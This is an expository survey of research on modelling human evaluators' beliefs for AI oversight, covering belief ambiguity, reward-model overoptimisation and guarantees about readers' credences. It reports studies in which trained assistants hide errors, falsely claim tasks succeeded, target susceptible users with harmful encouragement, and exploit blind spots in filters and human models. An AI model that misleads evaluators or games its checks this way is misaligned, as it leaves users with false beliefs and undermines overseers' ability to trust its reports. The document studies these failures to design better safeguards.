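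Lang and colleagues call the set of undetectable changes the ambiguity and write it as ker *B* ∩ im Γ, the overlap of two sets. The kernel, ker *B*, contains every change to the values of runs that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every log. Γ adds up the rewards of the states in a run, and im Γ contains every set of run values that this can produce. Even unlimited feedback leaves her true values indistinguishable from others that differ by a member of the ambiguity or by a constant.

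In a second example, the overlap contains only zero. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation prints nothing, so a log that mentions only Python may mean that the agent installed NumPy or that it stopped. The states the agent passes through when it stops also appear in runs with unambiguous logs, so the developer can work out the value of stopping from those runs. The developer can then work out the value of the silent installation from the evaluator's feedback on the ambiguous log.

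The researchers tried both kinds of training on four cases.

| Task | Evaluator's belief after a log that mentions only the first package | Agent trained without *B* | Agent trained with the exact *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success | 0.5 that the agent hid a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success | 0.9 that the agent hid a failure | Tries CUDA visibly | Stops (best) |
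| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 0.9 that NumPy is installed | Stops | Installs with default log (best) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 0.1 that NumPy is installed | Installs with a long log she dislikes | Installs with default log (best) |

Using *B* gave the best policy in three of the four cases, while ignoring it never did. But the ambiguity remains in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second to luck, so the theory explains only the two NumPy successes. The evaluator was also a formula, and the researchers specified its beliefs themselves. The experiment therefore shows that the correction can work when *B* is exactly right, but nobody knows *B* exactly for a real person.

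### When the beliefs are slightly wrong

Lang and colleagues also prove a reassuring result about small mistakes. Suppose there is no ambiguity, and the developer's version of *B* differs from the true one by at most ρ, where ρ is small enough. Then

error in the inferred values ≤ ρ × size of the true values × a factor that depends on *B*

The limit on the error is the size of the mistake in the model of the evaluator multiplied by a factor, so halving the mistake halves the limit. But the factor can be very large when the evaluator's beliefs are close to being ambiguous.

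Suppose an evaluator values success at 10 and failure at 0, and compares two logs. Her credence in success is 0.9 after reading the first log and 0.1 after reading the second, so she values the first log 8 points more than the second. A developer who thinks her credences are 0.91 and 0.09 will divide 8 by their difference, 0.82, and infer that success is worth about 9.8 more to her than failure, which is close to the true figure of 10.

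Another evaluator with the same values finds the logs nearly uninformative, so her credences are 0.51 and 0.49, and she values the first log only 0.2 more than the second. If the developer thinks her credences are 0.52 and 0.48, success appears to be worth only 0.2 ÷ 0.04 = 5 more than failure. The error in each credence is again 0.01, but it now halves the answer. If the developer swaps the two credences, an error of 0.02 in each, the answer is −10 and the evaluator appears to prefer failure. The requirement that ρ be small enough rules out such cases, but a developer who doesn't know the true *B* can't easily check that it holds.

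The theorem also limits only mistakes about what the evaluator values, so she can still end up with false beliefs. In the second CUDA case, the trained agent stops after installing the drivers, which is what she would want. But when she reads a log that mentions only the drivers, she is 90% sure that the agent hid a failed installation. A guarantee that limits her credence in a falsehood to 0.6 would fail here, even though the developer knew *B* exactly and the agent learned the best policy. To keep her beliefs accurate, a developer would have to reward the agent for doing so or give it a way to report that it had stopped.

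A model of the evaluator includes her beliefs and how her actions depend on her values. Mistakes about the second can be more dangerous. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies developers who infer values from demonstrations, such as recordings of someone playing a game. The developer picks the values that make the recorded actions most probable under an assumed model of the player.

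Their first result applies when actions can vary continuously. For any assumed model and any set of recordings, there is a possible player who differs from the model by as little as you like but whose values the developer gets badly wrong. Suppose one recording shows a player setting a thruster to exactly 0.4137. The true player's probabilities might have a tall, extremely narrow spike at that setting, and the spike's height might depend on the player's values. The spike contains hardly any of the total probability, so the model is nearly right overall. But the developer's method uses only the probabilities at the recorded settings, where the model is wrong.

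Real people are unlikely to have spikes at exactly the settings someone happens to record. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition, strong log-concavity, which roughly means that an action can't become less likely and then more likely again as one of the person's values increases. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even more valuable to them. Under this condition,

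average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2 ÷ *c*) × average difference between the model and the person

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The constant *c* is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on values. If *c* is 1 and the difference is 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, or an error of about 0.2. To halve that error, the developer must cut the difference to a quarter of its size.

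Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this natural-sounding condition fails. In their experiments with simulated biases and with recordings of real people, small mistakes in the model didn't cause large errors in the inferred values. They assume that the person's true values fit the data better than any others, so this result, like Lang and colleagues', doesn't address ambiguity.

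However, common modelling mistakes may not be small. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares developers who know what kind of irrationality a person has with developers who assume Boltzmann rationality by default. The default assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. One simulated person sees only a few steps ahead, so they walk to a nearby reward and miss a better one farther away. A developer who assumes the person can see both rewards concludes that the distant one can't be much better.

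### Telling values from mistakes

A developer who doesn't know *B* can't learn it from the same feedback as the evaluator's values, because that feedback, like a choice between bets, depends only on her credences multiplied by her values. In the CUDA example, if a hidden failure is worth 6 less to her than stopping, a *p*_hide of 0.5 takes 3 off the value of a silent log. If a hidden failure is worth only 3 less, certainty that the agent hid one also takes off 3, so she makes the same choices in both cases.

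Suppose the agent always tries CUDA and hides its failures. In the first case, she overestimates the failed runs and the agent shows deceptive inflation. In the second, she knows what a silent log means and prefers it to an error message, so the agent is giving her what she wants. A developer can't tell from her feedback which case is real.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by their values and a planner, which is a rule that turns values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. For any behaviour and any values, some planner produces that behaviour from those values, because a planner can ignore the values and always produce the observed behaviour.

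Suppose the programmer reads "All the tests I ran passed" and ships the broken module. She may want working software and have misunderstood the report, she may want to ship broken software and have understood it, or she may not care and ship everything. Watching her for longer wouldn't show which explanation is right, since Armstrong and Mindermann find that the ambiguity remains even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

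Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the values and the planner. By this measure, some of the simplest descriptions are absurd, such as one where the person values doing exactly what they do at every moment. A sensible description can also be reversed, so that the person wants the opposite and reliably gets it wrong, which predicts the same behavior and adds very little length. The argument depends on a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined, and someone could design a language in which the sensible description was the shortest.

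Developers therefore have to add normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about people's values or planners that observation can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share many such assumptions. Developers can quite safely assume that most programmers don't want to ship broken modules, which would already rule out two of the three explanations above. Experimenters who pay people for accurate answers similarly assume that their participants want the prize.

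The result matters more for manipulation. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI system manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where their behaviour serves their own values very badly. To apply this criterion, an auditor must first separate the person's values from their mistakes. A company accused of manipulation could always reply that its customers wanted what they chose, and no record of the customers' behaviour would refute that claim without a further assumption about what they value.

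### Modelling beliefs about features

A full belief matrix is too detailed for real use, because nobody reads a log and assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace it with beliefs about features, which are general properties the evaluator cares about. For code, these might be security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The model specifies both how strongly each feature is present in a piece of code and how strongly present the evaluator believes it to be. Her score for the code is the sum of the believed strengths, each multiplied by how much she likes the feature.

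Suppose an evaluator scores several pieces of code, and one is valid but contains a vulnerability that she misses. If she never notices a vulnerability in any of them, her scores contain no information about how much she dislikes vulnerabilities, and a developer could even infer that she likes them. Adding one example where she notices a vulnerability can fix this. Say she gives 1 to the code whose vulnerability she missed, because she believes it is valid and has no other features, and −4 to another valid piece whose vulnerability she noticed. The vulnerability must then be worth −5 to her, so the developer can correct her first score from 1 to −4.

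Lang and Forré call a model complete if the evaluator's feedback leaves no ambiguity about her values. One sufficient condition is that the features of every possible outcome can be obtained by adding and subtracting combinations of features she believed she saw. She can make mistakes, but she must notice each kind of problem at least some of the time, and the developer must know which problems she noticed and which she missed.

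A developer doesn't need to know exactly which features the evaluator has in mind. A model of the evaluator is enough if it covers the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can. The covering model may leave more ambiguity about the values because it is more flexible. If it leaves none, it gives the right values.

They illustrate this with a robot hand that should press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator sees the grid from below and can't tell some arrangements from their mirror images, but she doesn't care which way round the scene is. The developer can use a model that treats all sixteen arrangements of hand and button as different, as long as it requires mirrored or rotated arrangements to have equal value. This model covers hers and is complete. Without that requirement, the ambiguity returns, because a value of 1 for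 pressing in one arrangement and −1 in its mirror image would cancel out in everything she sees.

For real systems, Lang and Forré propose to build the covering model from foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data. Research on such models suggests that many human concepts correspond to simple directions in their internal activations, so the activations could serve as the features. The developer would use two versions of the model:

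1. One version reads what the evaluator saw and represents it as she would understand it.
2. The developer trains a probe to predict her scores from these activations.
3. The developer then attaches the probe to a second version, which reads everything that happened, and uses its output as the corrected score.

Lang and Forré have not tested the proposal, and they call the first step its most speculative part. They suggest three ways to carry it out. If the evaluator's only disadvantage is that she can't see part of the record, the developer can show the model the same limited view. Otherwise, the developer could instruct or train the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. Lang and Forré acknowledge that the instruction may change what the model writes without changing what it represents internally. An earlier version may also miss different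 things than people do.

The correction works only if the first version shares the evaluator's blind spots. If it detects the vulnerability she missed, it represents the two vulnerable pieces of code identically, although she scored one 1 and the other −4. If her other scores fix the value of validity at 1, the best-fitting probe gives both pieces −1.5, so a vulnerability appears to be worth −2.5 to her instead of −5. Unlike the result for the belief matrix, the theory of covering models doesn't yet include a limit on the damage from a model that only nearly covers the evaluator's. Lang and Forré leave that for future work.

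## How optimisation finds the errors in a human model

A human model can be accurate about nearly every message an assistant could write and still be wrong about the ones the assistant actually writes. This can happen when training rewards the assistant for leaving people with false beliefs that the human model doesn't predict. A guarantee then stops holding for real people, even though every check built on the human model still passes.

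### How a silent failure develops

Suppose a developer guarantees that no report from its AI assistant will leave a programmer with a credence above 0.6 that a broken module works. The developer runs every draft through a human model and blocks any draft for which the predicted credence is above 0.6. The developer also trains the assistant on programmers' ratings, and programmers tend to rate reports higher when the reports leave them confident in their software.

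During training, the assistant tries many wordings. The check blocks those the model predicts will mislead people. Among the rest, the reports that real programmers find most reassuring get the best ratings. If a report passes the check and still leaves a programmer at 0.75, the model's prediction must have been at least 0.15 too low. Training therefore makes the assistant more likely to write the reports that the model is most wrong about. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the assistant representing the check or the programmer's beliefs.

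### How much false belief selection adds

Suppose the model predicts a credence of 0.55 for every draft. The programmer's actual credence differs from this by a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. Errors are independent across drafts. A draft picked at random then leaves her at 0.55 on average, and above the limit of 0.6 about 16% of the time.

If the assistant instead sends the draft that leaves her most confident, it picks the draft with the largest error. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 drafts and 3.24 above it for 1,000. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the false confidence that the model didn't predict averages about 0.08 for 10 drafts and 0.16 for 1,000.

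| Drafts to choose from | Average unpredicted false belief | Programmer's average credence | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

The harm grows slowly, but choosing among just 10 drafts is enough to break the guarantee on average.

These figures assume that the assistant's reward depends only on how confident the programmer becomes. In practice, her rating also depends on other things, such as whether the report is short. If the reward and the model's error both follow normal distributions, then

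average unpredicted false belief = *r* × *σ* × *m*(*n*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the reward and the error, *σ* is the standard deviation of the errors, and *m*(*n*) is the average value of the largest of *n* standard normal draws. When *r* is 0.3, choosing among 1,000 drafts adds about 0.05 instead of 0.16.

An assistant also needs information about people's actual beliefs to exploit the model's errors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that selection using *M* comparisons between options can gain at most *σ*√(2 ln(1 + 2*M*)) if the options' values are independent and normal and every comparison is relevant to the task. If the human model's errors are treated as the values, 100 comparisons would allow a gain of up to 0.16. A shortage of feedback may therefore not protect the programmer much.

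Errors are harder to exploit when the drafts share them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is wrong by the same amount for every output still ranks the outputs correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no systematic damage. Likewise, if the human model underestimates the programmer's credence by 0.05 for every draft, the assistant creates no extra false belief by choosing among drafts with the same prediction. The guarantee would still fail for a draft with a predicted credence of 0.58, which would leave the programmer at 0.63. If the errors are only partly shared, with a correlation of 0.75 between any two drafts, choosing among 1,000 drafts adds half as much false belief as before, about 0.08.

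Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the model is exactly right about 499 of every 500 drafts, but the remaining one contains a phrase whose effect it mispredicts, and the programmer ends up at 0.95 instead of the predicted 0.55. The standard deviation of the errors is only about 0.018, so by that measure this model is much better than the first. A set of 10 drafts has a 2% chance of containing at least one such draft, but a set of 1,000 has an 86% chance. An auditor who tested 100 random drafts on real programmers would have an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong.

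### Why nothing sounds an alarm

The human model produces the number that the developer monitors. In the example, that number stays at 0.55 no matter how many drafts the assistant chooses from.

The people affected are unlikely to report the problem either, because they don't know that what they believe is false. The programmer may find out when the module fails, but by then she has already rated the report, and she may blame the failure on something else.

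People also seem poor at noticing false statements in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) checked the claims that AI and human persuaders made to thousands of people. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A developer who relied on complaints would therefore learn very little about the assistant's accuracy.

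### Over-optimised reward models

Researchers have studied this kind of selection most closely in reward models. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, so it is a limited human model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of people and trained "proxy" reward models on its preferences. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The proxy score rose throughout, but the gold score eventually fell, which the researchers call over-optimisation.

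Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. The improvement a proxy can support grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion to double the improvement. The results also resembled those of choosing among independent normal draws, which gives some support to the calculation above, although the experiment concerned reward models rather than people's beliefs.

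More accurate reward models don't always withstand optimisation better. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring do better on validation tasks than those that don't, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers optimise against the reward models. An auditor choosing between two human models would therefore need to consider more than how well each one predicts ordinary readers.

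A system can also look more competent as it gets worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points after training on a proxy reward. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. A client might well find them more convincing, though the experiment didn't measure clients' beliefs.

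### Evaluators who accept more wrong answers

Exploiting a reward model's errors doesn't necessarily mislead people, because they may see at once that an answer is bad. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people would be misled. They trained small language models to answer questions about a long text and to write programs. For question answering, they used two reward models. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed its two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

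They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved the models' outputs more often.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
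|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. One of them ran four tests on a wrong program, saw all four pass and was certain that the program worked, although it passed only 26.8% of the full set. Letting programmers run their own tests therefore protects them less when training has favoured programs that pass the tests people tend to write.

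In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge these results. They found that the training software had cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, so the language model could hardly learn to answer correctly. Because the reward models weren't given the texts, they couldn't distinguish a correct answer from a plausible one.

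Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the cuts don't explain the whole difference. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, although the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

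The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say cutting long texts is common in practice, and that real supervisors often don't have time to read a long reference either. The second point seems fair, but their paper hadn't mentioned these features of the set-up. Its results are probably better evidence about systems that can't earn their reward by being right than about RLHF in general.

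### A small group of susceptible users

Wen and colleagues' model had no information about the person who would judge its work, so it could exploit only mistakes that many people make. An assistant trained on feedback from its own users can also learn which users are easiest to exploit. To study this, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

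In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed and users couldn't see the error. They tended to give bad ratings if the assistant mentioned it, so the assistant learned to claim that it had made the booking.

In another setting, users talked to the assistant as they would to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The researchers made only 2% of users likely to reward such encouragement. The assistant learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

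A group this small would barely change the average. If the human model correctly predicts a credence of 0.55 for 98% of programmers, and the other 2% end up at 0.95, the average is 0.558.

Williams and colleagues also tried using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success in the booking task, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter had the same weakness as a check built on a human model, because training favoured behaviour it failed to recognise as harmful.

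The users were simulated, and the researchers decided how they would respond. The experiment shows that training can find susceptible people if they exist, but not how many there are. The researchers argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies, which seems plausible.

### Later systems and real users

More recent experiments have found similar trade-offs. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test on political topics, paltering (misleading with true statements) increased by about 4% and weasel words by about 10%. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In a simulated election, votes rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. Both studies measured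 wording, which is a poor guide to what people come to believe.

Evidence from real users is less direct. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average.

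Training on those ratings could therefore make an assistant's replies more distorting. However, Sharma and colleagues rated how a conversation might affect someone, not what the person believed afterwards, and they note that some people may want to defer to an assistant. They also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the more distorting reply higher, so replacing users' ratings with such a model might not remove the problem.

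### Influence beyond what the model was tested on

The standard deviation of 0.05 would come from comparing the model with people's responses to a set of messages. If the assistant is more persuasive than whoever wrote those messages, the model's errors on the assistant's messages may be larger.

In a preprint first released in June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and had researched the issues in advance, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated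 effect as large as the AI average.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and started in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

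Most tests of human models involve weaker influence than this. For example, the simulated respondents that couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing only had to predict reactions to three Reddit comments. If the errors are twice as large for a highly persuasive assistant, choosing among 1,000 drafts adds 0.32 instead of 0.16, and the programmer ends up at 0.87.

These experiments measured persuasion about policies and donations, and the AI systems were instructed to persuade, so the results don't show that an assistant would deceive anyone about a module. AI's effect on people's views also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted them again 5 to 10 months later, but a programmer could ship the module well before a false belief faded.

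### When a modest error does modest harm

A system that gains nothing from false beliefs doesn't search for errors in the human model. If the assistant picks the shortest of 1,000 drafts, and length is unrelated to the model's errors, *r* is 0 and the choice adds no false belief on average. With normal errors and a standard deviation of 0.05, a draft with a predicted credence of 0.55 would leave the programmer's credence above 0.65 only about 2% of the time. If the assistant gains when she is well informed, *r* is negative and the search works in her favour. The best of 1,000 drafts could then leave her credence at 0.39.

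Wen and colleagues found some evidence for this. In a further experiment, they rewarded the models for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. The models became more accurate, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less than under the original rewards. People's confidence in the programs also came to match the programs' quality more closely.

A programmer who rates a report as soon as she reads it can reward false reassurance, but she is more likely to punish it if she rates the report after using the module for a month. The assistant also has less reason to mislead her when it can earn a good rating by repairing the module. When the repair is beyond it, a reassuring report may be the only way to score well, so the pressure to mislead could be strongest on the hardest tasks, where she is least able to check the work.

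A limit on the model's largest error would also cap the harm, whatever the assistant's incentives, but a low average error would not give this protection. If no prediction is ever wrong by more than 0.05, even choosing among a million drafts can't produce an error larger than 0.05. Lang and colleagues' reassuring theorem about small mistakes similarly assumes a limit on the size of the whole mistake.

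An assistant rewarded for leaving people with accurate beliefs can still gain from misleading them if a human model measures those beliefs, because the model's errors can raise the assistant's reward. Researchers have used such a measure to train a seller to reduce a simulated buyer's belief misalignment. Suppose drafts vary in how much false belief they cause, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the model's errors are independent of that variation and have the same standard deviation. Choosing the draft with the lowest predicted false belief out of 1,000 would appear to the developer to reduce the programmer's false belief by 0.23 compared with a random draft, but the real reduction would be only half that.

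## What a guarantee can honestly claim, and how to test it

A developer who can't rule out errors in a human model can still make a conditional promise that states how much error it allows for. For a model *M* of readers, the promise would be:

If a person's way of forming beliefs is within distance *d* of *M*, their credence in a false claim stays at or below *L* whatever message the system sends in a situation of type *S*.

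In the programmer's case, *L* might be 0.6, and *S* might cover reports on modules that the reader hasn't tested and gives about an even chance of working. The reader's initial belief matters because someone who already gives a broken module a 0.95 chance of working may continue to believe that whatever the assistant writes.

One can define the distance as the largest gap, over all messages in *S*, between the credence *M* predicts and the credence the person ends up with. If *d* is 0.05, the check has to block every report with a predicted credence above 0.55. That would block even "I ran 3 of the 40 tests and those passed", which leaves a reader with a credence of about 0.58. To permit that report, the developer needs a model accurate to within 0.02.

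An average gap is easier to estimate but doesn't support such a limit, because *M* can be nearly right on average and badly wrong about the one report the assistant sends. Hong and colleagues prove a negative result about inferring values that holds even when distance is measured as the largest divergence across all situations, because that measure still averages over what the person might do in each situation.

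A proof can show that the guarantee holds for everyone within *d*, but we need evidence about people to show that the programmer is within *d*.

### People in the world model

This promise fits the framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). In that framework, a system comes with a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't. In the programmer's case, *M* and *d* belong to the world model and *L* to the specification.

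Without a world model, a verifier can establish only how a system's output bits relate to its input bits. The programmer's belief is an outcome beyond those bits, so verifying a claim about it requires a world model that includes her. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that world models will often have to include people, but they doubt that anyone can build a highly accurate model of human behaviour that is also easy to inspect. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check all of them.

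"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0 to level 5. A simulated respondent would be at level 1, which is for trained black-box models. At level 5 there is no world model, and the specification has to hold in every possible world. A limit on false belief can't reach level 5, because every message would mislead some conceivable reader.

The guarantee weakens the longer the system runs, because the model could be wrong at each step. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a system that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one report in 1,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 reports and 37% for 1,000. But the error rate has to hold for the reports the assistant chooses to send, not just for drafts in general.

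In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because the developer now has to show that the world model matches the world. Nora Ammann, who co-authored the framework, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. She also argues that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit.

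But Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. She also considers the approach less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Both difficulties apply to a guarantee about one programmer's beliefs.

Ammann suggests requiring a proof that each answer is the only correct one, to stop a system from hiding dangerous content in its answers. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. One commenter asked how anyone could make a sound model of human psychology, and another proposed assuming that people are safe if they receive fewer than some number of bits. This might limit a long campaign of persuasion, but one bit is enough to mislead the programmer about whether her module works. If she expects to hear about any trouble, the assistant could mislead her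 just by declining to answer.

Interest in such guarantees has continued, though recent work has mostly concerned other problems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its priorities. ARIA, the British research funding agency, cancelled a competition for teams to develop specialised AI for its programme on such guarantees, because it expected general-purpose models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). The programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, gives the initial focus as cybersecurity, where many properties of software don't depend on what anyone believes.

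A developer also has to translate the promise into a formal language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning, so a proof based on one can give false assurance. For example, a translation might turn "don't mislead the programmer" into "don't misstate the number of tests". The message "All the tests I ran passed" would satisfy that rule but could still mislead the programmer.

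### Protecting several kinds of reader

A developer who doesn't know how programmers read reports could require the limit to hold for several kinds of reader at once, much as a cautious prosecutor plans for the worst-case judge. Suppose the module is broken and the assistant can say that it works, say that it is broken, or say nothing. Three readers each start with a credence of 0.5 that it works:

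- Ann believes what the assistant writes and reads nothing into silence.
- Beth also believes what it writes but expects it to report any trouble. She puts the probability of silence at 0.8 if the module works and 0.2 if it is broken.
- Carl expects the assistant to lie and reads nothing into silence.

The table shows each reader's credence that the module works after each message.

| Reader | "The module works" | "The module is broken" | Silence |
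|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Beth | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Carl | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

With a limit of 0.6, the assistant can protect Ann by telling the truth or by saying nothing. It has to tell the truth to protect both Ann and Beth, and say nothing to protect both Ann and Carl. It can't protect all three, because each option leaves at least one of them at 0.8 or higher.

The developer will probably exclude Carl from the guarantee, as consumer law excludes foolish readings of an advertisement. If many real users are like Carl, the developer could promise truthfulness or disclosure instead, which require knowing less about users.

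Even when a check covers only sensible readers, covering more of them blocks more useful messages. Ammann describes a comparable screening test for DNA, which would block any virus that could enter human cells but also some helpful gene therapies.

When the developer is unsure which readers to include, some mistakes do less harm than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) makes this point about inferring people's values, and suggests deliberately erring in the less harmful direction. For reassuring sentences, treating wary programmers as trusting is safer than the reverse because the check then only blocks some sentences unnecessarily, but this doesn't help Carl.

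### Limiting the search

The developer could also cap the number of drafts the assistant chooses from, which would give it less opportunity to find the model's errors. The earlier model predicts 0.55 for every draft, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the assistant sends the most reassuring of three drafts, the programmer ends up at 0.59 on average. With four drafts, the average is just over 0.6. Even with three, about 40% of reports would leave her above 0.6, so a cap alone wouldn't keep the promise.

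*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also mentions softening the ranking of candidates. For example, the assistant could write 1,000 drafts and send one chosen at random from the more reassuring half. This would add about 0.04 of false belief on average, compared with 0.16 for sending the most reassuring draft. It helps even more with rare, large errors, because it at most doubles each draft's chance of being sent, compared with choosing from all 1,000. If one draft in 500 has such an error, the chance of sending one is at most 0.4%, compared with 86% for sending the most reassuring draft.

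These limits apply only when the assistant chooses among finished drafts. If training has already made misleading phrases common, most of the 1,000 drafts may contain one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that optimizing an unreliable signal less strongly doesn't make it reliable.

How much search is safe depends on how often large errors occur. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), strong optimisation of an imperfect measure can remain useful if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a little information about what people want can be enough to improve on present performance if the system's capabilities are sufficiently limited. The developer still has to find the right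 limit. *MONA* (2025) points out that this is difficult when the overseer can't detect the exploitation, and silent failures are hard to detect.

Correcting errors one at a time may not help much either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how suppressing one known bias in a reward can shift optimization pressure to related biases. If the developer corrected the human model's prediction for "All the tests I ran passed", the assistant might learn to write "The test run was clean" instead.

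### Auditing with real people

An audit on real people can reveal errors that every check based on *M* would miss. Suppose an auditor gives 300 randomly chosen programmers one report each, drawn at random from the assistant's reports on broken modules, and none ends up above 0.6. If the assistant misled a share *p* of such programmers, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when *p* is just under 1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the share is at most about 1%. If one programmer were misled, the limit would rise to about 1.6%. To support a limit of 0.1%, the auditor would need to test about 3,000 programmers and find none misled.

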